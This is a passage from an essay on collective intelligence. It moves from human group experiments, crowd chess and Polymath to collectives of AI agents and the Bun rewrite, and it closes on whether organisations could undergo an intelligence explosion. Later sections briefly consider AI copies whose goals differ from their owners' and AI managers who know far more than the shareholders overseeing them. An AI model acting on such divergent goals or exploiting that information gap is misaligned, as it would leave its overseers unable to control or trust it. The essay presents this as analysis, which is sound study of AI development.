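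The bias did not make the managers less successful, since a red worker was as likely to succeed as a blue one. If intelligence is only success at one's goals, the groups that shared were at least as intelligent as those that didn't. But many of their members probably believed, falsely, that red workers were better, and this harmed the blue workers. A group like this might also be slow to notice if blue workers improved, since managers who had stopped hiring them would not see the change.

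The 17% gain is over the average isolated manager. One of the isolated managers may well have found the best colour early and earned more than any linked manager. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that sharing helps a group find a clearly better option but can make it overconfident when the options are about equal. The group cannot easily tell which situation it is in.

### What short experiments leave out

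Nearly all these groups consisted of strangers who had similar knowledge and too little time to develop different expertise, so they could gain little from specialisation. Laboratory groups also can't recruit an expert when they discover they need one, or write down a procedure for their successors.

Even a little shared experience may improve a group's performance. According to AI Impacts, McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than groups formed for the experiment. Earlier research had found that groups of strangers were no better at it than individuals. If shared experience also helps with other tasks, experiments with strangers underestimate established teams.

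These experiments may also make institutions look more capable than they are, because participants have few reasons to deceive one another, whereas an engineer who reports a delay may lose her bonus. In Gao and Bai's experiment, everyone automatically saw accurate results from everyone else. Few companies have such reliable information-sharing between departments.

The experiments provide the least evidence about the effects of group size. In Riedl and colleagues' data, the average group had fewer than four members. Taylor and Faust found no gain beyond two people, and Laughlin and colleagues found none beyond three. In both experiments, everyone worked on the same problem at once, so additional members had no separate jobs to do. The results therefore don't show that organizations that divide up work, such as hospitals, gain nothing from having more than three people.

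## What very large groups achieve, and where size stops helping

Psychologists have mostly tested groups of fewer than six people, but companies and research fields have thousands of members. Chess provides a fairly direct test of whether enough ordinary people working together could do the work of a much better mind, because a crowd can play against a single champion.

### Kasparov versus the World

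From June to October 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played one game against "the World", a team made up of anyone who voted on a Microsoft website. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the site posted Kasparov's move every other day at 3 p.m., with recommendations from four coaches aged 14 to 19. Voters had until 9 the next morning to choose a reply, and the World played the move with the most votes.

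*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about three million people visited the site, but only about 5,000 voted. Between 90% and 95% of the voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American coach, collected their ideas and refutations in one growing tree of variations and used it to argue for her recommendations. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, sometimes by a narrow margin, as on move 26, when it won by 42.61% to 42.14%.

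The World's most original move, its tenth, also came from Krush. She found it while looking at positions on a pocket chess set at a tournament in Philadelphia, and nobody had played it in a recorded game. She told another coach and the bulletin board about it, and two Russian grandmasters endorsed it. The crowd contributed by recognising the move's merit and voting for it. Kasparov called it "a great move".

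The voting became less reliable later in the game. On move 51 the analysts' choice lost by 34% to 39%, and somebody claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible, so a member of the team demonstrated the method by single-handedly casting 5% of the votes for a move that gave away the queen. On move 58 an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and voters chose a move the analysts knew was bad. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

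Later computer analysis of the endgame suggests that the decisive error came from the analysts whom the voters had most reason to trust. The World could still have drawn after the votes it regretted on moves 51 and 52. Krush and the bulletin board then recommended the losing move, on move 54, in a position that nobody fully understood at the time. Étienne Bacrot, another coach, had suggested a move that would have drawn. By move 58 the game was lost whatever the voters chose.

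The game was less of a serial task than Arbital implies. The team had to wait for each of Kasparov's moves, but different people could then examine different replies at the same time. People on the bulletin board did this well enough to hold off the world champion for four months, which hardly any of them could have done alone. But the team had some very strong players. Alexander Khalifman, who exchanged analysis with Krush, won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game. Kasparov also had an advantage, because he was reading the bulletin board.

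### Bigger crowds

A larger crowd has since done better, as we would expect if size were what mattered. In 2025, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reports that each side had 24 hours per move. According to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, 35% of voters chose a fifth move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and that move lost the vote by only 700.

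But about 70,000 people had lost to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand the year before, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. The largest crowd, 225,054 people, then lost to Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher and International Master, one title below grandmaster. *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* quotes him as saying he had mainly hoped to avoid embarrassment.

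Single games are weak evidence, and some voters may have consulted chess programs, which now play far better than Carlsen. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a crowd gets stronger as it grows. We would expect this if a crowd's strength depends mainly on a few leading analysts and on whether the others follow them, because another 100,000 voters would then add very little analysis and might add votes for a blunder.

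### The Polymath project

Mathematics provides a more successful example. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible, and invited anyone to help with an unsolved problem in the comments. He wanted an elementary proof of a theorem about a kind of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If you mark any fixed share of the cells, say 1%, and the board has enough dimensions, some of the marked cells must form a complete line. The known proof was very indirect.

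Many comments arrived within a day. After 37 days and roughly 800 substantial comments, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved, and the participants published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath. Only 27 people had contributed. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) notes that a small fraction of them wrote most of the content, notably Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists. Nearly all the others supplied something that influenced the argument. The project therefore shows what a few dozen mathematicians can do together when two of them are among the best in the world, but it provides little evidence about large groups of ordinary people.

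*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes how the guidelines encouraged a rapid exchange of informal ideas. The participants did not divide the proof into separate jobs the way engineers divide the work on an airliner. Someone who was stuck could post a half-finished thought, and a person who knew a different technique might see how to continue. Ana and Ben got the same benefit from taking turns on the same design. It can speed up even a serial argument, because the person best placed to take each step can do so.

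A later project shows more clearly that a group can be extremely good at improving an existing argument, though in this case the two main ideas came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 70 million apart. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes how the eighth Polymath project set out to understand and improve his proof, and within months cut 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard, who was not part of the project, then reached 600 by a new method, which Tao had also found independently. The project used this method to lower the figure to 246.

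Mathematicians also used the same format to check a claimed proof that P is not equal to NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. They soon agreed that the errors were probably beyond repair. A crowd suits this kind of work because many people can look for mistakes at once, and one good objection is enough to refute a proof.

### How much time extra people can save

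In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what a computer can gain from extra processors, and it applies equally to people. If a fraction $s$ of a job is serial, and $N$ people share the rest equally, they finish the job faster than one person by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose a job would take one person 100 weeks, and that person must spend the first five deciding what to build before anyone else can start. Ninety-five people could then do the remaining 95 weeks of work in one week, so the whole job would take six weeks. Even with a million people it would take more than five, so adding people can never speed up the job more than twentyfold.

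| Serial share of the job | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |

At 5%, a hundred people finish the job nearly 17 times faster than one person would, and adding nine hundred more raises that to just under 20 times. The formula covers only speed and assumes that one person could eventually do the whole job. No one could build an airliner alone, so the formula is not evidence against the gains from specialisation.

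Organisations can partly avoid the limit by doing some of the serial thinking in advance. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as any individual because the company has already spent months or years working out whom to put there and what they should do. Krush had likewise studied her tenth move for over a week before she had a chance to use it. But this preparation works only for events people can foresee. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, the next four turns can go 810,000 ways, and nobody can prepare an answer to each.

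Amdahl's formula also leaves out the work that adding people creates. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left and their manager hires ten more. The new programmers need two months of training, which takes up half of each experienced programmer's time. After two months the original team has done only half of the remaining work, and all twenty need another two weeks to finish. If ten months of work had been left, the larger team would have finished in six and a half months. Brooks's observation therefore applies mostly to projects that are nearly complete, which is when managers discover that they are late.

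### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Communication becomes harder much faster than a group grows. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand people form 499,500. If everyone in a group of a thousand spent five minutes a week talking to each of the others, each person would talk for more than 80 hours a week.

A hierarchy avoids this. If everybody except the head reports to one person, a thousand people need only 999 links. But messages have to travel further. Suppose a thousand workers have three levels of managers above them, and each manager has ten direct subordinates. If a worker in one division sends a message through the managers to a worker in another, six people have to pass it on in turn, counting the sender. If each gets the point across nine times out of ten, the message arrives intact only 53% of the time. Managers also have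 to leave things out, since none of them could repeat everything that ten people tell them, and important warnings can be lost as a result.

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner called such problems "process losses". He held that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity, meaning what the members could achieve if they used their abilities perfectly, minus these losses. Some losses come from poor coordination and others from reduced effort. The standard illustration is an older experiment by Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, who found that eight people pulling a rope together pulled only about half as hard as their separate efforts would suggest. They may have pulled at slightly different moments. But in a 1974 experiment by Alan Ingham and colleagues, blindfolded people pulled less hard when they merely believed that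 others were pulling behind them, so some of the loss came from reduced effort.

Steiner's equation is closer to a definition than a discovery, because anything that keeps a group below its potential counts as a process loss. It is useful because it separates failures caused by process losses from failures caused by low potential. A badly run group of engineers might improve a great deal with better organisation, but a group of chess amateurs might lose to Kasparov even with no process losses.

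### Large and small teams in science

Scientists increasingly work in teams, and their record suggests that teamwork helps. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

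That figure is per paper, so if four scientists could have written four papers separately in the time they spent on one together, the advantage per person falls to about 1.6 times. Papers with more authors also have more people to publicise and cite them, although the advantage of teams remained when Wuchty and colleagues excluded self-citations.

Citations also do not distinguish a paper that opens a new direction from one that extends an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to separate the two, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They looked at what later authors cited. If those who cite a paper also cite the earlier work it built on, it probably developed that work. If they cite the paper alone, it has probably replaced what came before. The measure is

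$$D = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, $n_2$ the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and $n_3$ the number that cite only its sources. A paper with 60 citations of the first kind, 20 of the second and 20 of the third scores 0.4. Wu and colleagues found that $D$ fell steadily as teams grew. Much of the pattern remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so it was not simply that bold people prefer to work alone.

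Some achievements do require large teams. In 1916 Einstein used his theory of general relativity to predict gravitational waves, and it took a collaboration of about a thousand scientists to detect them in 2015, with instruments that could measure a change far smaller than a proton over a distance of four kilometres. No individual could have built those instruments, however clever. But a collaboration that large would have been little help in thinking of general relativity. The prime-gap results follow much the same pattern on a smaller scale.

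### More researchers, less progress from each

The whole research community is the largest group that people have ever set to work on intellectual problems, and its output has not kept pace with its size. The best-known case in Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity, the rate of growth divided by the number of researchers, has halved about every 13 years.

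The decline in what each researcher achieves depends partly on measuring progress in percentages, as economists naturally do because they want to explain growth rates. Doubling the transistors on a leading chip meant adding about 2,300 in 1971 and more than a billion by 2014. Each researcher now adds thousands of times more transistors than in 1971, even though the percentage gain per researcher has fallen.

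If progress per researcher has fallen, one reason may be that the remaining problems are harder. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* described how this happened in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple once someone had thought of them. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking graphene and another material in perfectly clean layers, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. The physicist had done one of the easy experiments himself but could not do another as easy, because those discoveries had already been made.

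Another commenter blamed poor organisation. Using four lists of important advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the extra scientists added nothing to the total. He thought this happened because scientists in a field can pay attention to only a limited number of papers, and mostly read what others already cite. On this view, fixing the way science spreads and rewards discoveries would speed up progress enormously, even if scientists were no cleverer.

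His lists are weak evidence, because people who compile histories of great discoveries tend to choose a similar number for each generation. The physicist also asked whether we would keep our present rate of progress if we shrank science to its size in the 1700s, which seems very unlikely. But the point about attention has better support. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations and found that when a field publishes very many papers in a year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely become famous.

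Harder problems and bad organisation would both make output per scientist fall as science grows, so their effects are difficult to separate. The chip industry is some evidence that harder problems matter more. Chip makers compete fiercely and can measure within months whether an idea works, so they have strong reason to adopt a good one whoever proposes it, yet their output per researcher shows one of the clearest declines. In academic fields, judging a paper takes longer and reputation counts for more, so bad organisation probably explains more of the decline there.

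Harder problems can also make groups harder to coordinate. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer to reach the frontier or specialise more narrowly. He found that American inventors were getting older at their first patent and working in larger teams. A field may therefore need more people to cover what one person used to know, and those people have to keep one another informed.

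### A tree of people answering small questions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way of organising people that would make the most of large numbers. He called it HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

1. A person receives a question and has a short time, say 15 minutes, to answer it.
2. She can break it into smaller questions and send each one to somebody else.
3. Each of those people has 15 minutes too, and can do the same.
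4. At the bottom, the questions are simple enough to answer directly. The answers go back up, and at every level someone combines them.

If everyone asks ten questions and there are six levels below the first person, the tree contains 1,111,111 people, who together do about 140 years of full-time work. When all the questions on a level can go out at once, the first person gets an answer in under two hours. But if each person needs the answer to one question before writing the next, the same work takes about 32 years, even if it continues day and night. So Amdahl's limit applies to the tree as it does to any other group.

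Christiano hoped that such a tree could match a reasoner far more able than anyone in it. He wanted to train AI systems to imitate the tree's answers, because an ordinary person could do each step and others could follow it. He did not expect anyone to hire a million people.

A large enough tree of people could carry out any computer program, because every program consists of tiny steps. Enough clerks with pencils could work out AlphaGo's next move, but somebody would first have to give them AlphaGo's instructions, and the skill at Go would come from those instructions. Christiano's proposal is interesting only if the people in the tree can find good ways to divide up a question that none of them could answer alone.

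Ought, a non-profit laboratory, began testing this idea with people in about 2018. In one experiment, programmers tackled mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a problem and then left code and notes for the next person, who had not seen it before. The teams solved some of the puzzles, but everyone spent part of their ten minutes working out what earlier people had meant. Ought then tried the easier job of judging answers instead of producing them, with participants who each saw only a small part of the argument. These were small pilot studies, and none showed a group of short-term workers matching a much more able person who had plenty of time. The results suggest that passing on context is a serious difficulty even in small teams, though they do not refute Christiano, whose tree would be vastly larger. Ought later turned to building AI tools for research.

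Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that many people who each think briefly and exchange written messages may never match one person who thinks deeply. Suppose a hundred people share a thousand-page case file, ten pages each. A detective who read the whole file might notice that a train ticket on page 40 contradicts a remark on page 900. The person with page 40 will probably leave the ticket out of her summary, because nothing on her ten pages makes it look important. The group could compare every pair of readers' pages, which takes 4,950 comparisons, but finding a clue that depends on three readers' pages could take 161,700. Arbital similarly suggests that some problems need one big brain with fast internal connections, and that people who have to put everything into words cannot replace it.

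A large enough tree could make all 161,700 comparisons, so this objection shows only that the tree would be very inefficient. Knowledge that people cannot put into words is a harder problem. An experienced physicist may feel that an equation looks wrong long before she can say why, a sense she acquired by working on hundreds of problems over many years. Someone with 15 minutes cannot acquire it or get it from her notes. Having everyone guess would not replace it either, because adding people helps little when each has almost no chance of the right insight. Filling the tree with experienced physicists would help, but the tree would then depend on the individual ability that a large number of people was meant to replace.

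## How collectives of AI systems differ from human organisations

When Ought's programmers worked on puzzles in relay, each spent part of their ten minutes working out what earlier people had meant. A copy of an AI system could skip this step, because it can start with everything the original has learned. Advantages like this are the main reason to think that many AI systems, each about as capable as a person, could together be a superintelligence even though no single one is.

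Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, all sped up by orders of magnitude, would not together be an ASI. Whether anyone could afford so many depends on how long computing keeps getting cheaper. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

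They use "human-level" to mean roughly as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, which makes the claim less convincing. Unlike the world's population, a billion copies of a median person would include nobody like the mathematician Terence Tao. One reply is that the first such systems will already be superhuman at many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues expect. Another is that owners would copy the best system they had. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI engineers as good as its most famous ones.

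### Central direction or a market

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could work together. One is central direction, where a planner gathers information from a very large number of agents, possibly all copies of a single system, and decides what each should do next. Large human organisations can't work like this because no chief executive has time to hear from 100,000 people.

The alternative is a market of specialised agents. An agent that designs drugs might pay another to predict the shape of a protein, choosing among sellers by price and track record. As in human markets, nobody would plan the whole system. Some groups of agents might form fully automated companies whose goals differ from those of their members.

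Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to suit different situations. Centrally directed copies have most of the advantages over human organisations, since agents in a market may have competing interests and reasons to withhold information.

### Copying and speed

Copying removes most of the cost of hiring and training. In the earlier example of Brooks's law, ten new programmers delayed a project by two weeks because they needed training. Ten copies of programmers already on the job would need none, and all twenty could finish the remaining two months of work in one month if it divided evenly. A company could also copy whole teams that work well together, as the essay on automated firms suggests, and could halt copies when it had no work for them without losing their experience. (Its author is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.)

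However, copies share their original's blind spots. If one copy overlooks a flaw in the design of a bridge, a thousand copies with the same information will probably overlook it too, and their agreement will make the bridge look safer than it is. The panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent ones had this problem. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical systems can gain from working together, even with different instructions. In their view, specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" are one general model with different instructions. Mixing models from different developers might produce more varied mistakes, but such models can't share what they learn as easily.

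Unlike extra people, faster computers could also speed up work that must be done in sequence. The job that took 95 people six weeks, including five weeks of planning, would take about four days if everyone thought ten times as fast.

Collectives of AI systems would still have to wait for results from the real world. If a drug takes six weeks to design and two years to test, designing it ten times as fast shortens the whole project by only about 5%. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is also a limit to how much anyone can speed up the manufacture of better chips.

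### Sharing what they learn

A person who has learned a job over ten years can pass on only part of that knowledge, and slowly, whereas identical AI systems could share what they learn much more directly. When a neural network learns from an example, the training program makes small changes to its internal numbers, and copies can pool these changes. One copy's experience with a rare kind of engine failure could then improve all of them. The essay on automated firms describes a hypothetical central system that repeatedly sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn.

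Sharing lessons among AI systems would prevent waste like an engineer spending a year on a problem a colleague has already solved. But a false lesson, such as the preference for one colour of worker in Gao and Bai's hiring experiment, would spread just as easily.

A record of someone else's decisions can also mislead, as Genewein and colleagues briefly mention. Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients who look very ill. A system that learns from the hospital's records may conclude that the drug is dangerous, because the records don't show how ill the patients looked. The advantage as a whole is also limited for now, because developers usually stop changing a model's internal numbers before releasing it, and learning continuously on the job remains an unsolved problem.

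Communication might improve as much as learning does. The message that had a 53% chance of getting through three levels of managers intact would have a 90% chance if the worker could send it directly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers.

Someone still has to work out which messages matter. If a million copies each wrote a page an hour, the planner would receive a million pages an hour, and the important clue might be spread across three of them. Slow communication may even be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form abstract ideas partly because they can communicate only a little at a time, and that machines without this limit might not learn to form them. The essay on automated firms likewise suggests that AI systems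 might choose to send short messages, since compressing a thought can turn it into an insight.

### Common goals

The essay on automated firms claims that AI copies would all work for the company's profit, so they would not have the conflicting interests that lead employees to hide delays or leave work to others. If so, a company could do without many of its inspections and incentive schemes.

The claim assumes that the copies share the same goal and that it is the one the owners intended. Copies with different jobs may also behave as if they had different goals, much as a sales department and a safety department do. According to the essay itself, conflict between managers and shareholders will get worse, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. It adds that a company's plans need an outside test, such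 as profit, because a million copies could otherwise agree on a strategy that customers hate.

Some disagreement is also useful, because people often notice mistakes in one another's suggestions, as they did in Shaw's experiment. An organisation of copies would have to create this disagreement deliberately, for example by telling some copies to look for faults in others' work.

### Small teams with the same budget

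Today's AI systems have few of these advantages, but researchers can already test whether working together helps them. A group of agents might do better than a single agent just because it usually uses more computing power. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the "collaboration gain".

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that one agent can do with the group's whole budget. If $\Gamma$ is above 1, organisation has added something. This is the best-member standard with a stricter baseline, since the single agent also gets everyone else's share of the computing.

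Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of up to four across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the single agents proportionally more rounds of reasoning to keep the comparison fair. Agents in a team either worked separately, discussed the task as equals, followed a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

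| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | $\Gamma$ for that team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 1.81 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | 1.09 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 1.06 |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 0.98 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 0.61 |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could look into news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. Teams whose members worked separately did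 worst, at 17%.

Performance changed by an average of −0.3% across all six sets of tasks and all four kinds of team. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. They attribute the losses partly to communication. A single agent has everything it has seen in one memory, whereas the members of a team must compress what they know into messages, which loses some of the information.

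The poor results for agents that worked separately are less informative than they look, because the program that combined their answers joined them together instead of taking a vote or choosing the best one. Kim and colleagues also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and we can learn little about a million agents from a test of four.

Comparing on an equal budget is the right way to test whether organisation helps, but it leaves out much of what makes large collectives powerful. A single agent with the budget of a thousand may have to work a thousand times as long. If it does as well as the group, $\Gamma$ is 1, even though the group finished much earlier. An ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it has to be fast as well as good, so a collective could qualify without any collaboration gain.

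A later test, reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), used larger teams to develop applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and the amount rose again in larger teams as coordination took more work. The amount of text processed doesn't measure quality, so teams of eight didn't necessarily build the best applications. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends treating such a team like a growing firm, and asking what one more agent would add and what resources it would use.

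### Two million agents without an organisation

In The Superminds Test, Li and colleagues studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's without anyone organising them. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects.

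Of these posts, 98.4% got no comments. Only 0.19% of the questions received a correct answer in at least one comment, whereas two models that commonly power MoltBook's agents correctly answered 7.0% and 15.7% when asked directly. Of the 35 questions that got comments, four received a correct answer in at least one comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the correct answer for three. The two models working alone correctly answered five and seven of the same 35. These numbers are too small to rank the models against the network, but they give no sign that discussion helped.

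Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks. They posted 103 primary-school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that a reader had to combine them. Only ten posts got a reply from an ordinary member, but 11 of the 12 attempts at an answer were right. In the simplest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply, and six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

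The network failed the best-member standard mainly because its members ignored one another. This counts against the idea that collective intelligence appears automatically in a large enough group, but it is weak evidence about what an organised collective could do. Nobody had asked MoltBook's agents to solve problems or given them a reason to, and two million people on a social network might not do much better if a stranger posted exam questions.

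### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

A much better organised collective of AI agents rewrote Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes using copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents took 11 days under his supervision. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have taken a full year.

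Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, then tested the procedure on three files. When he extended it to all 1,448, the agents immediately disrupted one another's work. One agent set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and an agent then ran a command to reset the files. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the files. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation then took about two days. The agents spent about 12 more hours correcting about 1,600 errors that prevented the translated code from running.

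Sumner also gave the copies opposing jobs. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others had to find reasons why the code was wrong, and they saw only the code, not the writer's reasoning. They caught several serious bugs in code that looked plausible, including one that would have released the same memory twice. Copies can therefore correct some of one another's mistakes if they have different information and instructions, though we don't know how many mistakes they all missed.

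The main check was Bun's existing tests, which made about a million individual checks and did not depend on AI reviewers' opinions. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. There is also some outside evidence that the new version works. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was apparently running on millions of devices. Willison noted that it had so far appeared only in test builds of Bun, not in a regular release. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and nobody has independently checked his estimate of a year.

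The number of hours worked helps explain the speed. Sixty-four agents working day and night for 11 days would put in about 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of an engineer's working time, so they could have outpaced a team of five without being any faster or cleverer per hour. Matching those hours with people would take nearly 200 engineers in three shifts, and few managers could recruit them, train them and get useful work from them within 11 days. The AI collective had the advantage of being able to grow to that size almost at once.

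### Hundreds of mathematical papers

Translating a program has a clear right answer, since the new program should do what the old one did. Mathematical research requires new ideas, but it also allows strict checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced in August 2026 that its AI had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then put the proofs into a formal language that a program called Lean can check step by step.

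Lean can't check whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems its AI had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, we can't judge how reliable the system is from its ten successes.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI says that the results without them could contain errors. In February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had said that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without experts. If each manuscript took two weeks to read, one expert would need nearly 28 years to read all 722.

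It is also unclear how far the copies of the model worked as a collective. If each worked on its own problem, they were like the ten therapists who worked separately, although their combined output would still be far greater than any one mathematician's.

AI did worse when success depended more on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since July. Even so, the mathematics published in October does not overturn this result, because a proof's soundness does not depend on who reads it, whereas researchers can run a study of AI systems perfectly and still ask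 the wrong question or misread the answer.

### Did AI beat organisations or individuals?

The Bun project is the clearest case of AI doing a team's work, but the team was small. If the team had five engineers, their year of work would be 1/40,000 of the 200,000 person-years in Genewein and colleagues' illustration of an ASI. Porting Bun was also far easier to divide and check than designing an airliner. The result was partly Sumner's, because he chose the method and corrected it when it failed, and nobody knows how well the agents would have done without him.

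In mathematics, the comparison is mostly with individuals and small groups, since few proofs need large teams. An AI that solves an old problem does beat the whole research community in one sense, because nobody in it had found the answer. How impressive this is depends on how hard people had tried, since hundreds of mathematicians have failed to solve some open problems, while only a few have taken an interest in others. In the NeurIPS test, the AI did not even match the small groups of researchers who wrote the papers.

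Breadth is harder to judge because these successes came from different systems. One company's model translated the software and another's wrote the proofs. A collective that did both, and ran a hospital as well as its current staff do, would be much closer to a superintelligence than any of these systems.

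## What human institutions show about the development and control of AI

For centuries, people have built and governed organisations stronger than any individual. If these organisations resemble AI in the right ways, their history is evidence about how AI will develop and whether people can control it. Writers disagree about whether this history is reassuring or alarming.

### Why no company has improved itself without limit

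Some AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve the design again, and soon far surpasses everyone. The history of organisations suggests an objection:

1. Organisations already outperform individuals at many tasks.
2. They try to become more capable, and often use one improvement to make the next.
3. No organisation has had an intelligence explosion.
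4. So we should not expect one from AI.

The information scientist Sebastian Benthall defended the first two premises in an online essay and the discussion that followed. Companies hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research, and he counted the computers as part of the company's intelligence. He also discussed programmers who write task-tracking software and use it to organise their own work, so that each improvement makes them better at producing the next version. He still thought we should worry, but less about hostile machines and more about hostile organisations, which already exist. Katja Grace put the third premise to her reading group as a question, asking whether people thought organisations were unlikely to have an intelligence explosion just because they hadn't had one yet.

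Whether improvements run away depends on how much each one contributes to the next. Suppose better software makes the programmers 10% more productive, and they use the extra time to find another improvement worth half as much, then another worth half as much again. The gains add up to about 20% and then stop. In general, if each gain leads to another that is $k$ times as large, a first gain of $g$ leads to a total of

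$$\frac{g}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is less than 1. If $k$ is more than 1, there is no limit. At 1.2, for example, the tenth gain is already about five times the first.

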